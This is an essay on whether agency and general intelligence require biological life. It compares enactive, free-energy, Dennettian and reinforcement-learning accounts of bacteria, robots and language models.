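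The standard example is a bacterium in water that has more sugar in one direction. *Escherichia coli* swims fairly straight for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It is too small to compare the two ends of its body reliably, so it compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration has been rising, it delays the next tumble. Its runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than its runs away, and it gradually moves up the gradient. The sugar it absorbs fuels the reactions that rebuild its membrane, its receptors and the filaments it swims with.

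Thompson (2012) says that bacteria swim up a sucrose gradient because sucrose is food for them, and more of it is better than less. A chemist could describe the sucrose completely without calling it food. Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, adds that sucrose would lose its meaning as food if the bacterium were not there. Enactive theorists say the bacterium is engaged in sense-making, which means treating things as good or bad for its own continued existence. Varela used to say that living is sense-making, although Thompson recalls the exact phrase only from conversation.

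In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use, and that mutants unable to digest a certain sugar still swim towards it. Their receptors respond to the molecule whether or not it benefits the cell. An enactivist can say that these mutants are making a mistake, and that it is a mistake only because they need food. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, count the possibility of failure as part of acting towards a goal. This reply preserves the idea that the cell has norms, but it weakens the claim that the cell itself tells good conditions from bad, since evolution seems to have largely determined in advance which chemicals the cell swims towards.

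Some theorists doubt that scientists should talk about norms here. *Living systems* points out that describing nature in terms of purpose and value usually reflects a human bias, and asks whether organisms are different enough to be an exception. Thompson acknowledges that enactive ideas about agency and value partly conflict with the original theory of autopoiesis. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a cell's norms belong to its own organisation and do not depend on an observer. They are right that the cell in the toy case will run out of energy whether or not anyone is watching. It is harder to settle whether that fact should be described as "value", and calling it a norm does not show that the cell cares what happens to it.

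### From life to mind

Maturana went further and wrote that "living as a process is a process of cognition". By cognition he meant acting in ways relevant to maintaining oneself. On this definition, organisms without a nervous system also have cognition, and a nervous system lets an animal interact with far more of the world than a single cell can. Thompson later expressed the idea as "where there is life there is mind", and philosophers call it the continuity of life and mind.

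Bogotá explains that the slogan can be a claim about life and mind themselves, that mental capacities are enriched versions of capacities all organisms have. Or it can be a claim about science, that researchers need the same concepts to explain life and mind. Someone could accept the claim about science and still doubt that bacteria have anything like a mind.

Many people think a theory must be wrong if it counts bacteria as cognitive. They object that if swimming towards sugar is cognition, the word no longer captures what is special about a crow that bends a wire into a hook. The best reply is that Maturana's definition sets only a minimum, so the crow and the bacterium can both meet it and still differ enormously. Similarly, Legg and Hutter's formula gives a score even to a program that acts at random, and nobody takes this to mean that the program is clever. Thompson also does not infer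 that bacteria feel anything. He distinguishes responding to what is good for oneself from feeling pleasure, and he thinks that neither the case for sentience in all organisms nor the case for restricting it to animals is conclusive.

A more serious problem is that the bacterium can show only that life is sufficient for a minimal kind of cognition, not that it is necessary, because the example provides no evidence about lifeless things. Thompson reports that the core idea of the enactive approach is that autonomous sense-making is both necessary and sufficient for cognition. "Autonomous" here means self-maintaining, and Varela wanted the term to cover more than cells, including nervous systems and immune systems. Strictly, then, the necessary condition is self-maintenance, not biology. The argument that cognition is impossible without self-maintenance depends mostly on what machines seem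 to lack.

### What present machines lack

When a language model answers a user, its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Nor does the answer repair a chip or generate electricity. A bacterium that swims the wrong way has less energy to rebuild itself, but a mistake leaves the model no worse off. So in enactive terms, nothing in the conversation is good or bad for the model.

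One objection is that good answers do help a model persist, because companies keep running the models that answer well. A farmer also keeps a dairy cow for her milk, but the cow uses the grass he supplies to maintain her own body, while the company does all the maintenance on the model. Training is a closer parallel, because wrong answers then change the model's weights. Even then, engineers decide what counts as a wrong answer, and the model does not have to correct its mistakes to go on existing.

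Froese and Ziemke raise the same difficulty about robots. They discuss a robot with two inputs that are supposed to represent hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but only the people who labelled them regard them as hunger and thirst. If an engineer swapped the labels and left the wiring alone, the robot would behave as before. They conclude that adding a "value system" to a robot does not make anything valuable to the robot. The problem of meaning, as they call it, is how to build a system for which things matter from its own point of view, not just its designer's.

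Kiverstein and colleagues connect this with the practical problem of deciding what is relevant. Any information a machine has might be relevant to what it should do next, and it cannot check all of it. They argue that an organism does not have to search this way, because its needs already make some things stand out. In 2022 they wrote that engineers had found this sensitivity difficult to build. Their claim is partly about what machines can do, and that part can be tested on newer machines. But a machine might learn to pick out what is relevant to its users without anything being relevant to the machine itself.

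Froese and Ziemke set two requirements for an artificial agent with a point of view of its own.

- **Constitutive autonomy.** The system must produce and sustain its own identity under precarious conditions. Without this it cannot have goals of its own.
- **Adaptivity.** The system must regulate itself and its relation to its surroundings in response to what threatens or supports it. Without this it cannot make sense of its world.

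To meet these requirements, an enactive engineer would have to create conditions in which an agent can form and maintain itself, instead of assembling the agent. Von Uexküll observed that a watchmaker makes the parts and then puts them together, while a newt starts as one cell and grows its own parts. Froese and Ziemke admit that building a robot with a full metabolism is impractical and perhaps impossible.

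Some researchers have therefore tried an easier approach, which Di Paolo was the first to propose. They give the robot an ordinary body and look for self-maintenance in its behaviour. Kiverstein and colleagues use the term sensorimotor autonomy for patterns of moving and perceiving that sustain themselves, as a habit does when each repetition makes the next more likely. If such patterns can give a robot norms, a robot could have norms without being alive.

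Froese and Ziemke concede that none of this may matter to engineers. They wanted better scientific models of living minds, but someone who only wants a robot that works may not care whether it has a point of view.

### Whether mathematics can capture self-maintenance

An engineer who did want to build such an agent would need an exact statement of what self-maintenance is. One candidate is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston first proposed as a theory of the brain and later extended to all living things. Bogotá introduces it with body temperature. A person whose internal temperature reached 45°C would probably die, so living people almost never have that temperature. In the language of information theory, it has a high surprisal. The surprisal of a state s depends on its probability p(s):

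$$\text{surprisal}(s) = -\log_2 p(s)$$

A state that a body is in half of the time has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a state it is in only one time in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. To stay alive, an organism has to keep out of states with very high surprisal. It cannot calculate surprisal directly, but a more manageable quantity, called free energy, is never smaller than surprisal, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprisal low. An organism can do this by changing its expectations to fit what it senses, or by acting so that what it senses fits its expectations.

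This description fits too many things. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that it applies even to pendulums that fall into step with each other, and nobody thinks a pendulum has a point of view. They therefore distinguish systems that merely fit the mathematics from systems that choose actions by how much free energy they expect in the future. Their example of the second kind is a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food by choosing actions this way.

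Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer think that attempts to combine the free energy principle with enactive theory misread enactive theory. The free energy principle separates a system from its environment with a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket. A modeller can draw such a boundary around a pendulum, whereas a cell has to make its own membrane. Critics also argue that organisms develop in open-ended ways, as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly, while the mathematics describes systems that keep returning to familiar states regardless of their history. They add that the mathematics assumes agent and environment influence each other symmetrically, when only the agent regulates the relation between them.

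Kiverstein and colleagues reply that some systems repeatedly approach stable patterns without settling into one, and that the mathematics might describe the history of such systems well enough. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the models that would show this.

Even a perfect model would leave the main question open. In the simulated bacterium, a number stands for food, and nothing happens to the computer if that number falls to zero. Kiverstein and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they think the free energy principle needs the enactive approach to explain meaning. Engineers might use the mathematics to work out what a self-maintaining machine would have to do, but running the equations on an ordinary computer would not create one.

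### Goals that come from the makers

The biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein argue that when a machine seems to show agency, it is showing the agency of the people who made it. They think even the most basic agency exists only in cells. In their view, a virus lacks agency because a host cell has to copy the virus, and an ecosystem lacks it despite being very complex and full of agents. They also ask who would judge whether an AI's actions had succeeded. A delivery robot that goes to the wrong house has failed because the customer wanted the parcel somewhere else, but a bacterium that goes the wrong way may starve, which is a failure regardless of what anyone wanted from it.

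But where a goal came from need not affect how well a system pursues it. Chess programs can beat the programmers who gave them the aim of checkmate. People also take goals from one another, and a surveyor may map a coastline brilliantly even though her employer chose the task. Jaeger notes that organisms can refuse to act. The surveyor could resign, but that shows her independence rather than her skill at making maps. Soto and Sonnenschein could best reply that they are asking whose agency it is, not how effective it is. Their answer matters for responsibility. They say designers and users will be entirely to blame for any harm AI systems do, and they support regulating both the design and the use of AI.

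The origin of goals is also a problem for the view itself, because a bacterium does not choose its attraction to sugar. It inherits sugar receptors that natural selection produced. Jaeger is right that nobody told organisms to stay alive, since natural selection has no intentions. But if chemists assembled an exact copy of *E. coli* from bottled chemicals so that it would make insulin, that cell would have been made by people for a purpose.

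Froese and Ziemke could say that the copy has goals of its own, because whether something is autopoietic depends on how it is organised and not on where it came from. Soto and Sonnenschein cannot say this, because they treat descent from earlier organisms as one of the things that distinguish life from flames and other self-organising systems. Froese and Ziemke have the better answer, because the copy would starve in the same conditions as the original. If so, the fact that a machine was designed is not enough to show that it has no goals of its own. The objection to present machines is that they depend on people to keep them going.

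### Jaeger's three contrasts

Jaeger turns these ideas into a direct comparison between organisms and algorithms. He finds three differences.

The first is self-manufacture. Organisms make themselves and so can set their own goals, while people provide an algorithm's instructions, its data and the computer it runs on. Jaeger thinks this is easy to miss in language models because their task is so general, but somebody still gave them the task of finding patterns in huge amounts of text to complete phrases.

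The second is embodiment. Engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, so that the same program can run on many machines. A cell has no such division. Its genes carry information, but they are also molecules that the cell has to build and repair. Soto and Sonnenschein put even more weight on the material, arguing that although a hammer can be made of anything hard enough, life cannot be separated from the molecules it uses. This goes beyond the theory of autopoiesis, which allows the same organisation to exist in many chemicals.

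Researchers still disagree about how much the material matters to the mind. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, describe a shift over about half a century towards biological theories of cognition, followed by a more recent return towards the view that intelligence is not exclusive to organisms. They also warn against confusing a description with the thing it describes. For example, a program could simulate the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine, but the governor itself is not calculating anything.

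A simulated bacterium does not eat, which supports Jaeger's view that copying the behaviour of life is different from being alive. But the same reasoning doesn't always work for intelligence. A program that simulates a mathematician writing a correct proof does produce a correct proof. Much of the disagreement between Jaeger and Turing is about whether thinking is more like eating or more like writing a proof.

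The third contrast is between large and small worlds, a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world every possibility is defined in advance, as in chess. In a large world information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and it may not be clear what the problem is. A camper woken by a scraping noise, for example, first has to work out whether there is a problem. Jaeger says that organisms live in a large world and that algorithms are always confined to a small one, however much data they have, because all their input comes in a format that someone defined beforehand.

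This last step is not well supported. Human eyes also turn everything they receive into nerve signals of a fixed kind, and that does not confine people to a small world. An AI agent that searches the web can come across facts its designers never knew. Jaeger's stronger point, that an algorithm cannot invent a new way of framing what it knows, is a prediction about what algorithms will do and could turn out to be false.

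Jaeger counts goal-setting as part of general intelligence, which draws the complaint that he wins the argument by definition. He reasonably replies that researchers who define intelligence as problem-solving take the problems as given and leave out the work of recognising them. Their definition favours machines as much as his favours organisms. However, if recognising problems is what matters, people can test machines for it directly, without first deciding whether the machines are alive.

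### Three claims about life

The claim that intelligence requires a living agent can mean three things, and the argument from the cell supports some of them better than others.

The most ambitious claim is that any intelligence requires life. The enactive account of cognition comes close to this, but only because it defines cognition as a kind of self-maintenance. If intelligence is defined more neutrally, the fact that bacteria need sugar is no reason to think a lifeless thing could not be intelligent. This claim is also the hardest to reconcile with machines that prove theorems, unless its defenders deny that proving theorems takes intelligence.

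Jaeger makes the more moderate claim that life is necessary for general intelligence of the human kind. He explains that organisms come to recognise problems because their needs make some things matter more than others, but he does not show that this is the only way. A program might learn what people regard as a problem from the many complaints they have recorded. His claim is a serious hypothesis, but whether it is true depends on what machines turn out to be able to do.

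Froese and Ziemke make the narrower claim that present machines lack the kind of existence that makes anything matter to them. No achievement by a machine could refute this, because a machine could win Turing's game every time, or come top of Legg and Hutter's ranking, without caring whether it did. That makes the claim safer than Jaeger's but much less informative about what machines will do. It still relies on Jonas's doubtful inference from precariousness to concern. If that inference is sound, it applies to anything that has to keep working to exist, which might one day include a machine.

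## Views that allow agency without biological life

Some enactive theorists accept that engineers might one day build a machine that, unlike Jonas's torpedo, maintains itself as a cell does, and that such a machine would have goals of its own. Other philosophers require neither biological life nor self-maintenance, only that a system pursues goals. The two groups disagree about whether any existing machine has agency.

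### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), compared definitions from AI, robotics and biology. Most of these describe a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. They turned this description into three conditions and argued that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all three.

To be an individual, a system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, itself an agent, would need another observer, and so on. A cell needs no observer because it makes its own membrane.

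Interactional asymmetry requires an agent to be the source of what it does. This is surprisingly hard to define. An agent need not supply the energy for its actions, since a gliding bird uses the wind's. Nor can statistics always identify the agent, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in much the same way on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

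$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how they interact. The equations for S and E treat the agent and the environment alike. The equation for p, one of the conditions in Q, breaks this symmetry because the agent's own state changes p over some period T. For the diver, p might be whether she has ground under her feet. She changes it with her leg muscles, and gravity then pulls her down. If a gust of wind pushed her off, p would change in the same way, but the cause would be in E.

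Normativity requires this activity to serve goals or norms that come from the agent. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors are not actions because they serve no goal of hers. In the reverse case, a cold kitten gets the warmth its body needs when its mother pulls it closer, but this is not the kitten's action because the mother did the pulling. Norms also make it possible to fail, as a bacterium can when it searches for food and a planet cannot when it moves under gravity.

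Barandiaran and colleagues then describe an organisation that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes in which each process depends on another, supports another, and would run down if isolated. The network also adjusts its interactions with its environment in ways that help keep some of its processes going. The processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, or social habits. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) uses the same idea of self-maintaining organisation to trace agency from the simplest protocells to human autonomy.

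### Machines and groups with something at stake

Di Paolo described to Quanta Magazine an imaginary robot that might qualify as an agent. It can learn skills but keeps them only by using them. Using them can make it overheat, so it has to manage its temperature and energy while keeping in practice. It also needs its skills for the actions that restore its body. Suppose it can reach its charger only by climbing a ramp. It has to climb often enough to remember how, or it will run out of power, but not so often that it overheats.

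Di Paolo thinks that an autonomous robot would care about everything it did. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted such a robot, since they probably couldn't send it to Mars.

Nobody has built this robot, but Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran simulated part of the idea in 2014. Whenever their simulated robot sensed and moved in a particular way, the program strengthened the robot's tendency to move that way again in the same circumstances. Unused tendencies faded. Some patterns of movement lasted, as habits do, because the robot kept repeating them.

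One objection to the simulated bacterium is that its food is only a number standing for food. The robot simulation partly avoids this objection because the habit does not stand for anything else, and it really does disappear if the robot stops performing it. The programmer could save a copy, which would make the habit's existence less precarious, but a hospital does the same for a patient without removing her needs. It is harder to show that the habit's survival is good for the robot, since nail-biting also sustains itself and most nail-biters would be glad to stop.

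Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, looks for existing agents that are not organisms. One candidate is a person working so closely with a device that each continually affects what the other does. Another is a group that makes and enforces its own norms, as people in a queue do. Neither system is alive as a whole, but Tomczyk argues that both can meet the three conditions.

She also admits that the living parts are what enable them to do so. The device has nothing to pursue without the person, and there is no queue without people. Her argument therefore shows that an agent need not itself be an organism, but not that agents could exist in a world without organisms. She leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment, though she expects that if anyone builds an autonomous one, it will function like a living thing without being biologically alive.

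Tomczyk's argument also raises a problem for the individuality condition. The cognitive scientist Fred Cummins pointed out that if an observer treats the mother cat and her kitten as one system, the movement that warms the kitten comes from inside the system. The family then seems to meet all three conditions. Tomczyk accepts that boundaries depend partly on what a researcher wants to explain, but the condition was meant to avoid this dependence on an observer. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the cat and the kitten depend on each other less closely than the parts of a cell do. Individuality would then be a matter of degree, and they would have to say how much interdependence is enough.

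### Goals without self-maintenance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that there are several ways to predict what a chess computer will do. An engineer could study the physics of its circuits or read its program, but an opponent does better to assume that the computer wants to win and will choose good moves. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this stance reliably predicts.

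One objection is that this view counts too many things as agents. Dennett raised it with the example of a lectern. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. But anyone who knows that it is a heavy piece of furniture can already predict this. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate, since saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is 18 predicts that the heating will come on, but a one-line description of its switch predicts this equally well. The intentional stance is much more useful for the chess computer, whose moves would take far more work to predict without it.

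Another worry is that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett answered with a story about Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. They watch a woman answer the telephone and ask her husband to bring home some wine. A human bystander predicts that a car will soon stop outside and a man will get out with a bottle. The Martians can predict this too, but only by a huge calculation, and the bystander's success seems like magic to them. Dennett concluded that they have missed a real pattern in human behavior.

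This is a good defence of the claim that goal-directed behaviour is real, but it doesn't establish whose goal it is. If a child steers a remote-controlled car after a cat, an observer could predict the car's movements by assuming that it wants to catch the cat, but the child is the one who wants this. One way to find out where the agency is would be to cut the radio link, which would stop the car from chasing the cat. A chess program goes on finding good moves without its programmers, so it has more functional agency than the car, even though people gave it its aim. The intentional stance therefore makes agency too easy to attribute only for someone who ignores how the behaviour comes about.

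The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Such a system's choices affect what it faces next, and it learns to make choices that increase its total reward over a whole sequence of steps. By contrast, the labels chosen by a program that classifies photographs usually don't affect which photograph it gets next.

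Suppose that a learner in a simulated house earns a reward for opening a locked door, but nothing for picking up the key. A common method stores an estimate, Q, of how much reward each action will eventually lead to, and corrects it after each step:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r + V_{\text{next}} - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here r is the immediate reward, V is the reward the learner expects from its next situation, and α sets how fast it learns. If the learner rates picking up the key at 0.3, but expects 0.8 once it is holding the key, then with α = 0.5 the new estimate is

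$$0.3 + 0.5 \times (0 + 0.8 - 0.3) = 0.55$$

The key has become more attractive although it earned nothing by itself. In this way the learner comes to take steps towards a goal.

Butlin thinks that some reinforcement learners go further and do something that people could reasonably call acting for reasons. They use a model of their environment to work out where each action would lead. If someone bricks up the door, a learner with only stored estimates will keep fetching the key until experience lowers its estimate, while a learner with an accurate, updated model can predict at once that the key will be useless. Psychologists have looked for a similar difference in rats. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then separately made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with illness. When the rats were next given the lever,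 they pressed it less, even though no pellets came out. They seemed to have been pressing because of what they expected to get.

Dung describes a system's agency by its goal-directedness, its independence from outside control, its ability to affect the world directly, its capacity for long-term planning, and its ability to act for reasons. He rejects the search for a single threshold. A chess program may plan further ahead than a cat, but it can affect only a chessboard, and we can describe these differences without deciding which is more of an agent overall. Such a profile is more informative than a yes or no, and different parts of it may matter for different purposes. It will not satisfy someone who thinks a system could have all these abilities without having goals of its own.

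### What a language model is, if not an agent

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros test language models against the three conditions from 2009. They acknowledge that the models easily count as agents under a long-standing theory of the mind, which holds that thinking is drawing suitable conclusions from representations of the world. A person who reads a weather forecast and takes an umbrella is also reasoning from text. They reject the theory because a system can produce the right output without performing an action.

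Barandiaran and Almendros find it unclear what would count as the individual in a language model. It could be the text being processed, the network that transforms it, or the computer that runs the network, and none of these maintains itself by what it writes. The models also lack norms of their own, because engineers choose the measure of error used in training. They add that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. This is less convincing for a coding agent that runs its own tests, finds that one fails and rewrites the code. The surrounding program feeds the failure back to the model, so no person has to point it out. But the test only measures success at a task that somebody set.

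Barandiaran and Almendros are more willing to credit language models with asymmetry. They compare a bare language model with Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. Engineers give language models similar help, such as stored memories, written plans, checks on their own output, tools, and other models to work with. The text such a system writes becomes part of its next input, so the system partly sets the conditions under which it will continue. Barandiaran and Almendros say that it can partially escape its reactive nature by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through.

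"Transforming Agency" concludes that a language model is an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. An automaton carries out operations without human help, but people decide what those operations are for. The model's writing still reflects human purposes. Its letter of complaint reads as if the writer wants a refund because it learned from letters by people who did, and further training keeps its output within limits that people find acceptable. Users also supply purpose when they treat the system as a conversational partner, much as people rehearse an argument with an absent friend.

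Barandiaran and Almendros do not conclude that language models are unimportant or safe. They criticise people who dismiss the models as mere statistics and then treat human gullibility as the main danger. They also think the models can change human agency in a new way. A calculator helps someone carry out an intention she already has, but a writer who accepts a suggested paragraph may form her intention partly through the suggestion. They call the writer's kind of agency "midtended".

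Butlin could accept nearly all of this description and still call some of these automata agents. Barandiaran and Almendros often write about "autonomous agency", and their argument is strongest for agency of that kind. It does not show that a system of models and tools lacks functional agency, which depends on what the system reliably does.

### Four systems compared

These accounts classify a thermostat, a bacterium, a reinforcement learner and a language model with tools very differently. The table also includes a stricter criterion from López-Díaz and Gershenson, which requires both self-maintenance and anticipation, and a looser one from Floridi and Sanders, which requires interaction, independence and learning.

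| Criterion | Thermostat | Bacterium | Reinforcement learner | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | No | Yes | No | No |
| Interactional asymmetry | Slight | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Norms of its own | No | Yes | No | No |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Yes, but adds little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learned pursuit of goals (Butlin) | No | Doubtful | Yes | Depends on training |
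| Profile of abilities (Dung) | Almost none | Independent, but little planning | Strong within its task | Broad, but people set most tasks |
| Interaction, independence and learning | No | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
| Self-maintenance with anticipation | No | Needs evidence | No | No |

A thermostat comes close to being an agent only on Dennett's criterion, which is based on prediction and sets no minimum complexity. It also has a slight asymmetry, since turning on the heating changes how it and the room affect each other, but it does this in one fixed way and doesn't learn.

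The bacterium meets all three enactive conditions, and Barandiaran and colleagues use it as their model case. It does less well on criteria that involve learning. *E. coli* adjusts its sensitivity to the amount of sugar around it, which might count as learning in a very weak sense, but it pursues sugar because of evolution, not its own experience. Anticipation is doubtful for a similar reason. The cell's steering works because sugar that has been increasing along its path usually keeps increasing for a while. López-Díaz and Gershenson want experiments to answer questions like whether the cell anticipates this or just follows a useful rule that evolved.

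The verdict on the reinforcement learner changes the most. It learns to pursue a goal through its own interactions, as Butlin requires, but an engineer chose the reward. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms to originate outside an individual, as social norms do, if the individual adopts them and success or failure then affects that individual. Low rewards affect a learner during training by changing its weights. The learner therefore fails mainly on individuality. It does nothing to produce or maintain itself, so on their account there is no individual to adopt the norm.

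The language model with tools does best on the criteria about range and planning. Whether it meets Butlin's criterion depends on how it was trained. A model trained only to predict text has not learned from the results of its choices, but developers also train models by reinforcement on multi-step tasks. Whether the model learns after training is also arguable, because its weights normally stay fixed while it works, but it can keep notes and use them later.

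Only the living system meets all three enactive conditions, so a critic might suspect that the conditions presuppose life. A candle flame can test this suspicion. Its heat melts the wax and turns it to vapour, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. Each process would stop without the others, so a flame seems to meet the first half of the definition. The definition excludes it because it does not adjust its behaviour when the wax runs low, not because it is lifeless. Di Paolo's robot is also lifeless but might well meet the definition.

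López-Díaz and Gershenson have the opposite complaint. They group Barandiaran and colleagues with theorists who equate agency with robust goal-directedness, and warn that flames, hurricanes and thermostats also persist and restore a preferred state. This is unfair to the 2009 definition, which requires a network of processes that keep one another going. A thermostat doesn't meet that requirement, because its parts would last just as well if they were left unused.

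The conditions do take one idea from life, that a goal is a system's own only if the system's existence is at stake. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that otherwise the goal exists only for an observer. Dennett's Martians show that a goal can instead be a real pattern in what a system does, even if the system would survive failure. The enactive conditions are a reasonable definition of autonomous agency, but they are no reason to deny functional agency to machines.

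### Other ways to divide life, agency and intelligence

Luciano Floridi calls AI "agency without intelligence", which is almost the reverse of Chen and colleagues' oracle. He holds that an agent must be able to act without outside control. A dishwasher gets plates clean without washing them as a person would, and Floridi thinks AI similarly succeeds at tasks without the intelligence people would need for them. Barandiaran and Almendros find his idea of agency too liberal. They distinguish reaching for a bicycle, which is an action, from being blown into it by the wind, which is not, and they think a computer's output is not automatically an action either.

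Much of Floridi's disagreement with Chen and colleagues is about the word "intelligence". He reserves it for something like human understanding, while they infer it from performance. But his view is a useful reminder that a machine may be able to do a great deal in the world without understanding it as people do.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, holds that life and intelligence are both forms of computation. In 2024 he and his colleagues filled a computer's memory with thousands of short random programs. They repeatedly joined two at random, ran the result and separated them again, so that each program could overwrite part of the other. In many runs, programs that copied themselves eventually appeared and spread through the memory, although the researchers had not rewarded copying.

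Agüera y Arcas connects this with an argument by the mathematician John von Neumann. Before anyone knew the structure of DNA, von Neumann worked out that a machine that builds copies of itself would need stored instructions it could both follow and copy. On this view, a cell's handling of its genes is literally computation. Agüera y Arcas sees intelligence as largely the ability to predict and influence one's own future, which organisms need in order to last. He therefore agrees with Thompson that life and mind are continuous, but draws the opposite conclusion about computers.

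His experiment is good evidence that self-copying can arise without biology or design. It is weaker evidence about self-maintenance, because the programs did nothing to keep the computer running. *Strange (mental) machines* (Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, 2025) cites these programs as an example of protocognition, its term for simple intelligent behaviour that could exist before life. The paper uses "cognition" for the richer kind found in organisms, and calls restricting all intelligence to living things "excessively arbitrary".

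The neuroscientist Anil Seth separates consciousness from intelligence instead. He associates intelligence with doing things and consciousness with feeling, and thinks people tend to conflate them because humans have both. He finds it plausible that consciousness depends on life, since brains evolved to regulate living bodies, emotions are closely tied to that regulation, and brains have no clean division between software and hardware. If Seth is right, a machine could become extremely intelligent without feeling anything. He does not claim to have proved that life is necessary, and his evidence comes mostly from animals, in which consciousness and life always occur together. Someone who accepts his view could also accept much of what Jonas said about needs and concern, and still expect lifeless machines to solve any problem that people can.

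### Where biologists now draw the line

Biologists have not agreed on any of these divisions. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, by Giovanni Pezzulo and Michael Levin, starts from the definition of intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, which is usually attributed to William James. One of its examples is the tubes in a newt's kidney, where a ring of eight to ten cells normally surrounds the channel. When experimenters make the cells larger, fewer of them form the ring. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around to make the channel by itself, so the newt gets the same structure by a different mechanism.

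Levin and Pezzulo compare systems by their "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A bacterium deals with nearby sugar, while a person can work to stabilise food prices in the next century. They apply the idea to machines as well as organisms, and they count even a set temperature as a goal, so a thermostat has a tiny light cone. But a thermostat has only one means of reaching its goal, so it does not meet James's definition of intelligence.

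López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness. An open-ended system can change what it can sense and do, and even the norms that define its success, instead of choosing among fixed possibilities. In their view, a system can have some of these properties without others, rather than gaining them in a fixed evolutionary order, and they want to find out by experiment which can occur separately. They criticise theories that attribute agency to life without explaining how it arises, and they include artificial systems among the things their theory should cover. They concede that internal purpose alone would not distinguish every organism from every possible machine. One obstacle to testing such theories is that nobody has yet built a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

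Even enactive theorists disagree about whether simple organisms have purposes. Di Paolo and his colleagues say that a cell evaluates its situation. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues ask how it does so. If the evaluation is a physical change in the cell, and something has to evaluate that change too, the explanation never ends. If the change needs no further evaluation, a blind mechanism is enough. Di Paolo could accept the blind mechanism and say it counts as evaluation because it helps keep the cell alive. Some strict followers of Maturana's original theory go further, regarding the purposes of simple organisms as an illusion, like the sun's apparent movement around the Earth. If they are right, having no purposes of its own does not distinguish a machine from a bacterium.

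## Whether the lack of life limits what machines can do

Whether or not a bacterium has purposes, the claim that general intelligence requires life implies that there are things no algorithm will ever do, however much data and computing power it has.

Jaeger calls a problem well defined if someone can specify a starting state, a target state and a finite set of possible steps between them, as in a sliding-tile puzzle. Making a new colleague feel welcome is not well defined in this sense. He expects algorithms to beat people at many well-defined problems, including games, timetables and very long proofs. But he thinks they cannot compete with people at setting goals, coping with misleading information or working out which features of a situation matter. He calls this last difficulty the problem of relevance, and argues that no algorithm can solve it in general, because a program would have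 to identify the relevant possibilities before it could narrow its search to them.

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) predict more specifically that no algorithm can discover a truly new use for a thing.

### The argument from affordances

An affordance is something that an agent's surroundings offer it, for good or ill. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson. A step affords climbing, and a locked door keeps someone out. Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block, which people make to drive a car. It can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. Their argument has roughly these steps:

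1. General intelligence includes finding new uses for things, as when someone plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only draw conclusions from the categories and rules it starts with.
4. So an algorithm cannot find truly new uses, and cannot have general intelligence.

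They then imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only the engine block, which it is using as a paperweight. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and register that the corners are hard and sharp. But it cannot tell that this discovery is useful and that moving left was not. If the solution takes several such steps, they think the robot will reach it only by luck.

The block's uses as a paperweight and as a coconut-cracker both follow from other facts about it, such as its weight and hardness, so it doesn't matter that nobody can deduce the second use from the first. Roli and colleagues concede that a program could work out that the block can crack coconuts if it knew that the block has sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing on a sharp corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. The argument therefore depends on the premise that an algorithm is confined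 to the categories it starts with.

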